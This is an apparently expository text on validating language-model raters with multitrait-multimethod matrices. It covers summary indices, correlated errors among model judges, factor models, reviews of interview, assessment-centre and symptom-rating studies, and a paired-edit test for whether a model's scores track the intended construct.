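In a larger matrix, researchers can report how often each criterion holds. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) did this for language models that played invented people, using six traits and three pairs of methods. Same-trait agreement was significantly above zero in 99% of 360 tests, exceeded the baseline in 79%, and exceeded the correlations within one method in 71%. All three criteria held in 68% of the tests. Creative imagination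 and intellectual curiosity had the weakest results, perhaps because they overlap in meaning.

### Summary indices

Woehr, Putka and Bowler (2012), in *An examination of G-theory methods for modeling multitrait-multimethod data*, connect the matrix with generalizability theory. Four indices summarise it:

- Convergence is the average same-trait correlation between methods: (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.58) / 3 = 0.56.
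- The first discrimination index is convergence minus the average correlation between different traits and different methods: 0.56 − 0.36 = 0.20.
- The second discrimination index is convergence minus the average correlation between different traits within one method: 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06.
- Method variance is the average for different traits within one method minus the average for different traits and different methods: 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14.

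The first discrimination index always equals the second plus method variance, which is a useful check on the arithmetic. The abbreviations for the two kinds of different-trait correlation are easy to confuse, and *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* (Sylvara, Wang and colleagues), which uses the same indices, swaps them in its definitions.

The indices can also be read as shares of the variance in a typical score. About 0.36 comes from differences between replies that affect every trait and both methods. Another 0.20 is specific to a trait, 0.14 is specific to a method, and the remaining 0.30 is error and more complicated interactions.

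The 0.36 is hard to interpret because it may reflect either the general quality of the replies or an error that the human panel and the model share. Campbell and Fiske discuss a similar case, a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. A general factor accounted for 61% of the test's systematic variance, but that factor could have been either practical experience or familiarity with multiple-choice tests.

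Averages can also hide the failure at the help desk. The second discrimination index is slightly positive, which suggests that the trait matters more than the method, but the index subtracts an average of 0.50 that combines 0.32 for the human panel with 0.69 for the model. Calculated separately, the index is 0.24 for the human panel and −0.13 for the model (0.56 − 0.69). Method variance also differs, at −0.05 for the human panel and 0.33 for the model. The company should report both indices separately for each method.

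### What counts as a separate method

Campbell and Fiske distinguish reliability from validity by how different the methods are. Reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Most pairs of methods fall somewhere in between. The help desk could compare its model with any of the following:

| Second method | What it shares with the model's scores | What agreement would mean |
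|---|---|---|
| The same model with another prompt | Training and most of its habits | Mainly reliability |
| A model from another family | Much of the training data, and the same anchors | Weak evidence of validity |
| A human panel | The reply and the anchors | Stronger evidence, if the panel has not seen the model's scores |
| Self-report, such as a survey that asks customers whether they felt understood | Little | Strong evidence, though customers may judge the outcome instead of the reply |
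| Behaviour, such as whether the customer complains again | Very little | Strong evidence, though behaviour has many other causes |

Low agreement with the survey or with customers' behaviour would be harder to interpret than low agreement with the panel, because the survey and the behaviour may reflect a somewhat different construct. The company could also treat its two human raters as separate methods to see whether a single person passes the comparison that the model fails.

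Whether raters have seen each other's ratings also affects independence. In Campbell and Fiske's best example, 124 trainee psychologists rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days, and staff rated them too. For assertiveness, staff and teammate ratings correlated 0.71, while teammate and self-ratings correlated 0.46. The staff had already seen the other ratings, so Campbell and Fiske put most weight on the lower figure.

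Another of their examples supports scoring each trait in a separate call. When the same observers rated people's popularity and expansiveness in the same task, the two traits correlated 0.84 in one setting and 0.73 in another. When the two measures came from separate tasks, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.32. The methods also differed in other ways, so using separate tasks may not explain the whole gap.

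Independence takes more care when the subjects being rated are also language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used human ratings of behaviour as its main standard because model judges might share the biases of the models they rated.

### Why agreement between models can mislead

Suppose half the variance in each of two models' scores reflects empathy, 30% reflects an error that both make, and the rest is independent noise. The models then correlate 0.80, although only 0.50 of that comes from empathy. Someone who treated the models as independent methods would overestimate convergence.

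However, models can agree closely without sharing errors. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression predictions, gives the example of raters who each get 5% of yes-or-no answers wrong, independently of one another. When the two answers are equally common, any two of these raters correlate 0.81 because both are usually right. Researchers need trusted labels to detect shared errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used such labels to study judges that chose the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

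effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

This figure describes the precision of the judges' average error rate, so 3.5 judges could not necessarily replace the panel.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Wrong labels may account for part of this correlation, because when judges are this accurate, even a few mislabelled pairs make up a large share of their apparent errors.

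Other studies have found the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number with independent errors was less than one.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own for 450 of the pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overestimates the error the models share, because any mistake in a human rating affects both models' differences.

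#### Changing the model or the prompt

Changing the prompt does little to make judges' errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found that judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style. Using different model families may help more, but the evidence is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Hossain and colleagues found higher correlations within families than between them on one dataset, and the reverse on another.

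Language models can share mistakes even with a different kind of program. Rao and Callison-Burch compared them with "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. On all seven sets of graded criteria, the automated judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For learners' essays, their average weighted kappa was 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the labels. Noisy labels or a shared tendency to score low could explain that gap. They less easily explain why the language models repeated 96% of the errors about which one decision model, Jev, was most confident. If the errors were independent, about 50% would be expected.

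Hossain and colleagues found the least correlated errors (0.07) when they paired one of the strongest models with a small open one. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so this independence comes with lower accuracy.

#### The effect on the matrix

Suppose the help desk adds a second model as a third method, and it agrees with the human panel exactly as well as the first model does. The two models' ratings correlate 0.85 on average for the same trait and 0.70 for different traits. Convergence across all three pairs of methods rises from 0.56 to 0.66, although agreement with the human panel has not improved. The first discrimination index falls slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18.

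Campbell and Fiske noted that method variance shared by two methods raises all the correlations between them, so the gap between same-trait and different-trait correlations remains informative. Comparing those correlations protects against a shared error only if the error affects every trait alike. If both models score any apology as empathy, only their agreement on empathy rises, and the traits appear more distinct than they are. The company should therefore report each pair of methods separately and base its conclusions about validity on the pairs that include human raters.

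### Trait-method factor models

Factor models try to separate the influences of trait and method statistically. They express each score as

score = a × trait + b × method + error

The loadings a and b describe how strongly the score depends on the trait and the method, respectively. In the full version, traits can correlate with one another and so can methods, but traits cannot correlate with methods.

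The help desk's matrix is too small for this model. Its six scores give 15 correlations, but the model has 16 unknowns: six trait loadings, six method loadings, three correlations between traits and one between methods. The model therefore has no unique solution. Three traits and three methods would give 36 correlations for 24 unknowns.

Larger designs often fail too. Marsh and colleagues report that the software frequently finds no stable solution or returns impossible results, such as negative variances, even with data simulated to fit the model. One reason is that quite different combinations of trait and method effects can produce nearly the same correlations. If the human panel and the model share no method variance, the correlation between the accuracy and empathy traits is

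√((0.30 × 0.28) / (0.60 × 0.58)) = 0.49

If a shared preference for long replies has added 0.10 to each of those four correlations, the estimate becomes

√((0.20 × 0.18) / (0.50 × 0.48)) = 0.39

The four correlations are equally consistent with both estimates.

Researchers often restrict the model to get a stable solution. Some assume that the methods are uncorrelated. Others remove the method factors and let the errors of scores from the same method correlate. Others choose one method as a reference and give it no method factor. The trait factors then represent what the reference method measures apart from random error, and the remaining method factors represent how the other methods differ from it.

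The help desk could use the human panel as its reference. The human scores account for 47% of the reliable variance in the model's accuracy scores, 35% for clarity and 45% for empathy, calculated by squaring the corrected same-trait correlations. The rest is specific to the model. These remainders correlate 0.57 to 0.67 across the three traits, which again points to a common influence on the model's scores.

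This version suits a comparison between people and a language model because the human panel is a natural reference. But it counts anything the language model detects and the panel misses as a method effect. If the language model were the reference, anything only the panel detected would count as a method effect instead. Marsh and colleagues note that experts do not agree on which factor model is best.

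An alternative approach keeps Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Researchers ask several questions about each trait with each method, use the answers to estimate correlations free of random error, and then formally test whether the corrected matrix meets the criteria. Marsh and colleagues demonstrated this on motivation and achievement among 18,047 students, with five school subjects in place of methods. Correlations for the same construct in different subjects averaged 0.43. This was 0.28 higher than the average for different constructs in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than for different constructs within one subject. Most people would not treat the effect of the subject as a nuisance to be removed, since a student can enjoy biology and dislike physics. Removing the effect of a method calls for the same caution if the method picks up a real part of the construct.

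### How many traits, methods and items

The smallest possible design has two traits and two methods. Campbell and Fiske considered two clearly different methods enough to show convergence. Evidence that a trait is distinct applies only to the traits in the matrix, so they also recommended including at least two traits that should be unrelated to each other. The help desk's three traits are all aspects of a good reply, so adding a fourth, such as formality, would make the test more informative. For the full factor model, three traits and three methods are a practical minimum. Marsh and colleagues' approach also needs several rating questions for each combination of trait and method. They mostly used three to five, and the four yes-or-no questions from the construct map could be used for empathy.

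The number of items needed depends on the smallest difference that matters. With 200 replies, the company can be confident that same-trait agreement on empathy (0.58) exceeds the nearest baseline correlation (0.40). On the trait of clarity, the difference is smaller (0.50 against 0.42), and a test for two correlations that share a score gives a statistic of 1.2, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,070 replies, more than the company has. The matrix meets this criterion because 0.50 is higher than 0.42, but the evidence that the model distinguishes clarity from accuracy is weak.

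The replies also have to vary on every trait. If nearly all were accurate but they differed widely in empathy, only the correlations for accuracy would shrink. Campbell and Fiske considered this uneven restriction of range a greater hazard than restriction that affects all traits equally, because it can look like a difference in validity.

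## What multitrait-multimethod studies of language-model raters found

The closest real counterpart to the help-desk matrix comes from job interviews. Sylvara and colleagues had a chatbot interview 130 students and 88 working adults in the United States, then compared a language model's personality scores with those of human raters. The scores covered the standard Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness.

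### Chatbot interviews and the Big Five

The chatbot asked 15 questions about past behaviour at work, three for each trait, and participants typed their answers. Three trained raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 using behavioural anchors, and the average of their scores had a reliability of about 0.85. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, scored the answers using the questions and the same anchors, but received no scored examples. The study's two other methods were a personality questionnaire that participants filled in about themselves and an embedding program that scored the answers after Sylvara and colleagues had trained it on the human ratings.

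Llama's scores correlated with the human scores for the same trait at 0.68 on average among the students and 0.73 among the adults, but discrimination was weak across all four methods. The first discrimination index was 0.196 for the students and 0.110 for the adults. The second was 0.055 for the students and −0.134 for the adults, so the method mattered more than the trait among the adults. The article's text gives the second index as −0.074, which matches neither group's value in its tables.

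Most of the weakness comes from the questionnaire and the embedding program. The published correlations are detailed enough to calculate the second index for each pair of methods:

| Methods | Group | Same trait, different methods | Different traits, different methods | Different traits, same method | Second discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters and Llama | Students | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
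| Human raters and Llama | Adults | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Human raters and questionnaire | Students | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Human raters and questionnaire | Adults | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| Llama and questionnaire | Students | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
| Llama and questionnaire | Adults | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

The human and Llama scores met Campbell and Fiske's baseline criterion for all five traits in both groups, as well as the stricter criterion that the help-desk model failed. Some margins were narrow. Among the adults, human and Llama scores for conscientiousness correlated 0.74, but human scores for conscientiousness also correlated 0.70 with Llama's scores for openness. Llama's scores for different traits correlated with one another only slightly more than the human scores did (0.31 versus 0.27 among the students, 0.49 versus 0.44 among the adults).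 This fits the essay audit, in which no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater.

The interview made the traits easier to separate than they would be at the help desk. Each trait had its own questions and Llama scored the answers one at a time, so its score for one trait could not affect its score for the next. But using separate questions also makes the result harder to interpret. Llama and the human raters read the same three answers for extraversion and a different three for conscientiousness. If a participant answered the extraversion questions more carefully, both methods would give a higher score for extraversion, and their agreement would partly reflect effort rather than personality. Having both methods score every answer for all five traits would help to distinguish effort from personality. At the help desk, raters must judge accuracy, clarity and empathy from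 the same reply, so the company should not expect equally good discrimination between them.

Llama agreed with the participants' own questionnaires about as well as the human raters did. Both correlations were low, so the weak agreement is not specific to language models. The questionnaire and the interview may have measured somewhat different things, which is how Sylvara and colleagues explain the results for openness. The adults' questionnaires also barely separated the traits, with a correlation of 0.82 between agreeableness and conscientiousness. The shortness of the typed answers may also have contributed to the weak agreement. They averaged 48 words, compared with 166 in an earlier set of spoken interviews that used the same questions.

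Those spoken interviews also suggest that the agreement of 0.68 to 0.73 depends on people and model reading the same text. Before the main study, Sylvara and colleagues tried Llama on the 203 spoken interviews, which were in Swiss German. The original raters had interviewed the candidates in person, while Llama read an English translation of the transcript. The average correlation between their ratings and Llama's was 0.48.

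The correlations also don't show differences in average scores. Among the students, Llama's average score was 0.46 points above the human average for emotional stability and 0.53 points below it for openness. The human averages for the five traits were within 0.26 points of one another, but Llama's differed by up to 1.08 points. An employer who used the uncorrected scores to identify a candidate's strongest trait would pick emotional stability too often.

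Sylvara and colleagues also tested whether adding Llama's scores to the questionnaire scores improved predictions of six outcomes, such as stress and helpful behaviour at work. The improvement was significant in 9 of 60 analyses, compared with about three expected by chance. Eight of the nine involved agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness as predictors of helpfulness, job satisfaction or stress. The test was demanding for Llama because all the outcomes were self-reported, which favours the questionnaire.

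A better prompt may improve convergence, at least with this kind of interview. *Personality Auto-Scoring with Large Language Models Using a Realistic Accuracy Model* tested prompts based on the theory that people judge personality accurately only when relevant cues are available and they notice and use them. In 218 job-focused interviews, apparently the same ones, scores from these prompts agreed better with human ratings than scores from plain prompts did. In 303 life-story interviews, the two kinds of prompt did about equally well. The cues the models extracted overlapped only moderately with those human raters had marked, so similar scores can come from different evidence.

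### A neutral question as a check on the common influence

When a model's scores for different traits correlate, the matrix alone cannot show why. *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments* investigated this by adding a neutral question that was not meant to bring out any of the competencies being scored. 117 people answered it along with 12 interview questions about collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking, and a language model scored the answers on an 11-point scale. The competency scores correlated substantially with one another, but also with the score for the neutral question, so the study treats the shared variance as method variance.

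The researchers then removed the neutral score statistically from the score for each competency question. The idea is the same as in a partial correlation, which estimates how closely x and y are related among people with the same score on z:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

If leadership and collaboration scores correlate 0.60 and each correlates 0.50 with the neutral score, their partial correlation controlling for the neutral score is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47. The common influence therefore accounts for some of the original 0.60.

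With the neutral score removed, a factor analysis, which groups questions whose scores vary together, found three factors: collaboration, critical thinking, and communication combined with leadership. Critical thinking was related mainly to verbal reasoning, as one would hope. Communication and leadership were related mainly to open-mindedness, and collaboration to conscientiousness. Those two links are plausible but less obvious, since one might have expected links to extraversion and agreeableness.

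The study concludes that the scores measure more than a general response tendency. The model was supposed to score four competencies, but the evidence supports only three distinguishable ones. The analysis also used varimax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated, so it cannot show how independent the competencies are.

Adjusting for a neutral score can remove too much or too little. Someone who answers a neutral question clearly may be a good communicator, so the adjustment would discard part of the communication score. A single question also gives a noisy score, which can make the adjustment too small. If the neutral score in the example had a reliability of only 0.50, its error-free correlation with each competency would be 0.50 / √0.50 = 0.71, and correcting for this would lower the partial correlation from 0.47 to 0.20. Several neutral questions would give a better estimate. At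 the help desk, formality, the suggested fourth trait, could serve the same purpose.

### Personality from group discussions

In the chatbot study, the agreement between Llama and the questionnaires was about 0.20, which is close to the best result in a larger study, *From Tasks to Traits* (2026). In that study, 363 people took part in brief simulated group discussions online. Software transcribed the recordings and identified the speakers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash inferred each person's Big Five traits, narcissism and intelligence. The participants had also taken tests of these traits.

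The model's scores, averaged over four runs, had reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.92. Yet they correlated only 0.20 with the test scores for openness and intelligence, 0.12 to 0.16 for narcissism, extraversion and agreeableness, and 0.07 to 0.11 for emotional stability and conscientiousness. All but the correlation for conscientiousness were above chance, but even the highest correlations amount to only 4% shared variance. With reliabilities this high, noise between runs explains very little of why the correlations are so low.

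Eight trained human raters inferred the same traits from 100 of the transcripts, with four raters for each transcript. For most traits, their average ratings agreed less closely with the test scores than the model's ratings did. This is weak evidence that the model was better, because with 100 transcripts the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.15 runs from about −0.05 to 0.34. The results do suggest that a short discussion gives raters little information about personality.

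*From Tasks to Traits* lists discriminant validity among the limits of the model's scores, along with differences between men and women that could put one group at a disadvantage. It concludes that the scores, despite their high reliability, are not good enough to be used alone for selecting people, though they might be a cheap addition to other measures.

### Automated video interviews before prompted models

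*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it can be to judge discrimination when the matrix is incomplete. The study tested an earlier method than prompting a language model for scores. The researchers trained regression models to predict human ratings from the words in a transcript and from the output of BERT, an older language model that represents words in context. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, which developed the assessments, and so had an interest in the outcome.

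The programs scored 15 competencies, including adaptability, dependability and problem solving. Their scores correlated 0.66 on average with human ratings of the same competency, and their scores for different competencies correlated 0.58 with one another. When applicants were interviewed again, on average about six weeks later, their scores for the same competency correlated 0.72 with their first scores, not much higher than the correlation between different competencies.

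The gap between 0.66 and 0.58 is hard to interpret because the two figures come from different applicants. Liff and colleagues also gave the human raters separate interviews for each competency, to prevent halo in the training data. This was sensible for training, but it means nobody knows how strongly human ratings of different competencies would have correlated for the same applicants. If that correlation were also 0.58, the programs would be reproducing the human pattern, but if it were 0.30, they would be distinguishing between competencies less than people do.

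Liff and colleagues expected some overlap because, for example, dependability and drive for results both draw on conscientiousness. They also note that programs for different competencies can produce similar scores because they rely on many of the same features of the text. A prompted model avoids that problem, but its scores may still all reflect one general impression.

### Designs outside hiring

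#### Evidence of depression symptoms

*EviDial* reports the clearest separation of traits by language models. Five language-model protocols read transcripts of conversations about depression and judged whether each transcript contained enough information to assess each of nine symptoms, not how severe the symptoms were. Judgements of the same symptom by different protocols correlated at 0.74, while judgements of different symptoms by the same protocol correlated at 0.31.

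This task is easier than rating personality or empathy because a rater can check each topic separately. A transcript may discuss sleep at length and never mention appetite. Severity may be harder to separate, as in Lin's comparison of depression with trauma symptoms. The average also hides a large difference between languages. The two correlations were 0.84 and 0.51 in the Chinese transcripts, and 0.55 and 0.05 in the English ones. The Chinese set combines five collections. If some contain thorough interviews and others brief ones, that alone would make judgements of all the symptoms correlate.

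*EviDial* warns that these correlations "do not independently confirm construct validity". All five methods were language models, so they could all make the same mistake about what counts as evidence about sleep.

Later results in the same study support the warning. A newer panel of three models also separated the symptoms, with correlations of 0.51 for the same symptom and 0.24 for different ones. The researchers then altered transcripts, some in ways that should have changed the correct judgement and some in ways that should not have. People recovered the intended answer in 80–92% of cases, depending on the type of alteration, while individual models did so in 4–28%. A panel can therefore distinguish sleep from appetite but still misjudge whether there is enough evidence about sleep.

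The models did better on ordinary transcripts. Two people who could not see the models' answers labelled 120 transcript-symptom pairs, and a third settled their disagreements. The models' combined judgement matched the human label in 76.5% of cases. This check supports the judgements more directly than the 0.74 does, although it covers far fewer cases.

#### Models that play a persona

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* had language models play 75 well-known people and fictional characters, and 200 users whom the models knew from a single chat. In each role, the model filled in a personality questionnaire, chose what to do in everyday situations, and wrote free answers that another model rated. Only the last method uses a model as a rater, so the study is better evidence about consistent role-play than about rating.

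The study's pass rate on all three criteria was 68% for the well-known personas, and 75% and 63% for the two collections of chats. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met the criteria every time. Among the well-known personas, the correlations for creative imagination exceeded the baseline correlations in only 33% of tests and the correlations within one method in 18%.

The matrix included no human method, but website visitors had voted on the personalities of the well-known personas, which allows an outside check. When the models were given these personas only through quoted dialogue, their behaviour correlated 0.65 to 0.78 with their own questionnaire answers, depending on the model, and 0.47 to 0.55 with the votes. The same model produced both the questionnaire answers and the behaviour, so any fixed representation it had of the character would appear in both and could inflate their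 correlation. The gap may exaggerate this problem, because the votes are a rough standard and cover broader traits than the questionnaire.

#### Self-reports against human ratings

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared each model's answers to a questionnaire about its own behaviour with ratings from 151 people and three model judges. Across five traits, the average human rating of each model correlated 0.51 with the average judge rating. The models' self-reports correlated only 0.09 with the human ratings and 0.13 with the judges' ratings.

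The human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them cannot explain a correlation as low as 0.09. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but with only 25 models the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

On responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), self-reports correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher without human ratings would have taken the 0.53 as good evidence that both methods measured responsiveness. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so the usual corrections for style would not have exposed the problem. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the study did not correct for testing several traits, so the result needs replication.

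### Assessment centres and their human raters

Human raters have struggled to meet the same criteria for decades, most famously in assessment centres. There, job candidates complete several exercises, such as a role-play, a group discussion and an in-basket (a pile of messages to deal with). After each exercise, assessors rate the candidates on competencies such as problem solving or communication, which this literature usually calls dimensions. In the matrix, the dimensions are the traits and the exercises are the methods.

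*Large-scale investigation of the role of trait activation theory* (Lievens, Chasteen and colleagues, 2006) combined 30 multitrait-multimethod matrices from 1976 to 2004, covering 6,769 candidates. Ratings of the same dimension in different exercises correlated about 0.3, and ratings of different dimensions in the same exercise correlated more than 0.5. The second discrimination index, which is the first correlation minus the second, is therefore about −0.25. For example, a candidate's problem-solving score in a role-play is easier to predict from the communication score in the same role-play than from the problem-solving score in an in-basket exercise.

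#### The argument that the centres do not measure competencies

Even the correlation of 0.3 is not clear evidence of a competency, because a candidate who is good at everything will score well on problem solving in every exercise. Generalizability theory can separate this general effect from the effect of a single competency. *Assessment centers do not measure competencies* (Dewberry, 2024) reviews four large studies that did this and concludes that it is now "beyond reasonable doubt" that the centres measure general performance and performance in particular exercises. On this view, employers should stop using the centres to measure competencies, partly because the ratings do not support the feedback candidates receive about their strengths and weaknesses.

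A newer analysis, *What do assessment center ratings reflect?* (Ingold, Heimann and colleagues, 2026), combined 19 samples totalling 4,963 candidates and found broadly the same effects to be largest: general differences between candidates, and differences in how each candidate did from one exercise to another. But all the reliable components of the ratings, including the one for stable competencies, varied substantially between samples, so it is risky to apply a verdict about assessment centres in general to any particular one.

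#### The trait-activation reply

Trait activation theory offers a more favourable explanation. People express a trait only when the situation gives them a reason to, so a candidate's behaviour may really differ between exercises. A group discussion gives an extravert many chances to influence others, whereas an in-basket exercise gives few. Low agreement between ratings from those two exercises would then accurately reflect the candidate's behaviour.

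To test the theory, Lievens and colleagues asked experts which exercises would bring out each of the Big Five traits, and which traits each dimension reflected. Across exercises, ratings of the same dimension correlated 0.33 when both exercises brought out the relevant trait and 0.27 otherwise. Within an exercise, ratings of different dimensions correlated 0.57 when the dimensions reflected the same trait and 0.53 when they reflected different traits. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but Lievens and colleagues call the effects "rather small". Even in the conditions most favourable to the theory, ratings of the same dimension in different exercises correlated well below ratings of different dimensions in the same exercise (0.33 against 0.53).

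The theory is a more persuasive defence of the assessors than of competency scores. If someone leads a group well but handles a one-to-one meeting badly, the assessors may have rated both exercises correctly. A single leadership score would still mislead, because it would not describe the person in either situation. Dewberry considers whether assessment centres measure competencies that change with the situation, but suggests that the evidence for this may result from how the centres are usually designed.

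#### What the comparison means for model raters

The assessment-centre figures do not show that language models separate traits better than people. In the chatbot study, Llama and the human raters scored the same answers, so the methods differed only in the rater. In an assessment centre, the methods are different exercises, which is a much harder test of whether a trait is stable. Agreement between Llama and the questionnaires, where the source of information also changed, was no higher than agreement between assessment-centre exercises.

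The distinction would matter if the help desk used the model to assess its agents as well as their replies. It could average each agent's scores separately for billing questions, technical faults and complaints, and treat these three kinds of request as the methods. Suppose agents' empathy scores for billing questions correlated 0.30 with their empathy scores for complaints, while their empathy and clarity scores within complaints correlated 0.55. The company should then tell agents how well they handle complaints, and avoid calling them empathetic or unempathetic in general. This advice would hold even if the model agreed more closely with the human raters on individual replies.

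### The studies side by side

Correlations for the same trait are highest when the methods share a text or a model, and much lower when they use different information. The discrimination column gives the average correlation between different traits within one method, unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Traits | Methods | Human reference | Convergence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sylvara and colleagues | Big Five | Llama 3.1 and human raters, same answers | Three trained raters | 0.68 (students), 0.73 (adults) | 0.29 (students), 0.47 (adults) |
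| *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments* | Four competencies | One language model, with a neutral question | Measures of personality and verbal reasoning | Different factors related to different measures | Three factors after removing the neutral score |
| *From Tasks to Traits* | Big Five, narcissism, intelligence | Gemini 2.0 Flash and trait tests | Trait tests, and eight raters for 100 transcripts | 0.07–0.20 with the tests | Listed as a limitation |
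| Liff and colleagues | 15 competencies | Trained regression models and human ratings | Trained raters | 0.66 | 0.58, from other applicants |
| *EviDial* | Whether nine symptoms can be assessed | Five language-model protocols | None in the matrix, separate check of 120 cases | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* | Six personality traits | Questionnaire, choices and rated answers, all from models | None in the matrix, public votes for 75 personas | 0.73, 0.69 and 0.61 in three collections | All criteria met in 68%, 75% and 63% of tests |
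| *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* | Five behaviours of models | Self-reports, human ratings and model judges | 151 raters | 0.51 (people and judges), 0.09 (people and self-reports) | – |
| Lievens and colleagues | Assessment-centre dimensions | Different exercises | Human assessors throughout | 0.27–0.33 | 0.53–0.57 |

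## Testing whether the score follows the construct or something that goes with it

In the chatbot interviews, Llama's scores correlated about 0.7 with the human scores for the same trait, but that figure does not show which features of the answers Llama or the human raters responded to. A model can match human scores by responding to something that usually accompanies the construct, such as length, tone or topic. At the help desk, agents who name a customer's difficulty usually write more, so a model that measured only length would often score empathy correctly.

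### Why agreement statistics miss the problem

Suppose a human rater and two models mark whether each of 200 replies names the customer's difficulty. The human rater marks 100 replies yes, of which 90 are long, and 100 no, of which 90 are short. Model A marks every long reply yes and every short one no. Model B bases its answers on whether the reply names the difficulty, but makes random mistakes on 10 of the human rater's yes replies and 10 of the no replies. Both models match the human rater on 180 replies, with a kappa of 0.80, and their tables of model answers against human answers are identical, so no statistic calculated from those tables can distinguish the two models.

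Model A's mistakes are all on the ten long replies that don't name the difficulty and the ten short ones that do. Someone who already suspected that length was affecting the scores could check such replies, but an ordinary sample contains few of them, and length is only one of many features that could be responsible. The errors would matter more if the link between length and empathy changed. For example, if managers asked agents to write shorter replies, Model A's empathy scores would fall sharply even if agents named the difficulty just as often.

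### The paired-edit test

A paired-edit test breaks that link on purpose. One edit changes the surface of a reply but not its empathy, and the score should stay the same. Another changes the empathy with as little other change as possible, and the score should move. For the customer whose invoice export fails on the night a tax return is due, the versions might be:

| Version | Reply | Expected score |
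|---|---|---|
| Original | "I'm sorry the export failed on the night your return is due. Please reinstall the app." | 4 |
| Surface edit | "I'm sorry the export failed on the night your return is due. Please reinstall the app, which you will find under Downloads on our website." | 4 |
| Empathy edit | "I'm sorry for the trouble and any inconvenience this may have caused. Please reinstall the app." | 3 |

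The empathy edit still apologises and has as many words as the original, so a model that scores apologies or length would not lower its score. The whole test takes five steps:

1. Draw replies from across the scale, leaving out any that the prompt uses as examples.
2. Write the edits, by hand or with a model from a different family than the rater. Some empathy edits should raise the level, so that a model cannot pass by marking down all edited text.
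3. Ask at least three people, who do not know which version is the original, whether one version shows more empathy. Keep only the pairs on which they confirm the intended answer.
4. Have the model score every version in a separate call, and score the originals twice to see how often scores change by chance.
5. Calculate invariance, the share of surface edits that leave the score unchanged, and sensitivity, the share of empathy edits that move it in the right direction.

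Suppose the company tests 100 edits of each kind. The score stays the same for 92 surface edits, rises for 4 and falls for 4. It moves in the right direction for 40 empathy edits. Invariance is 0.92 and sensitivity is 0.40, and about 4 of the 40 correct moves could be due to chance. The model's score rarely changes with surface edits, but it usually fails to follow changes in empathy.

Invariance and sensitivity are hard to interpret separately, because a model that gives every reply a 4 has perfect invariance but no sensitivity, and one that scores at random has some sensitivity but poor invariance. A five-point scale can also hide small changes in the model's scoring, so the company should compare average scores over several runs.

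### Seven models and overstated scientific claims

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* applied this kind of test to seven models that judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Two kinds of edit overstated a claim. Scope edits widened what it covered, for example from one river basin to all basins. Strength edits made it more forceful without changing what it covered, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". A third kind of edit changed only surface features.

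A model from one family wrote the edits, and a model from a second family checked that the facts were the same and that only the intended feature had changed. Three people then labelled all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. On average, any two of them agreed on 85% of pairs. At least two of the three confirmed 246 of the 288 scope and strength edits.

The researchers kept only 96 of the 190 surface edits. They had decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which agreement fell below 75%, and this removed both types that changed length. Early padding phrases such as "as is well known" had added claims, and the annotators disagreed about whether a more precise description changes a claim. The remaining surface edits covered formatting, formality and clause order, so the study's invariance figure does not show whether scores stay the same when length changes. A help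 desk that adds detail to a reply could run into the same difficulty, so people have to check the surface edits too.

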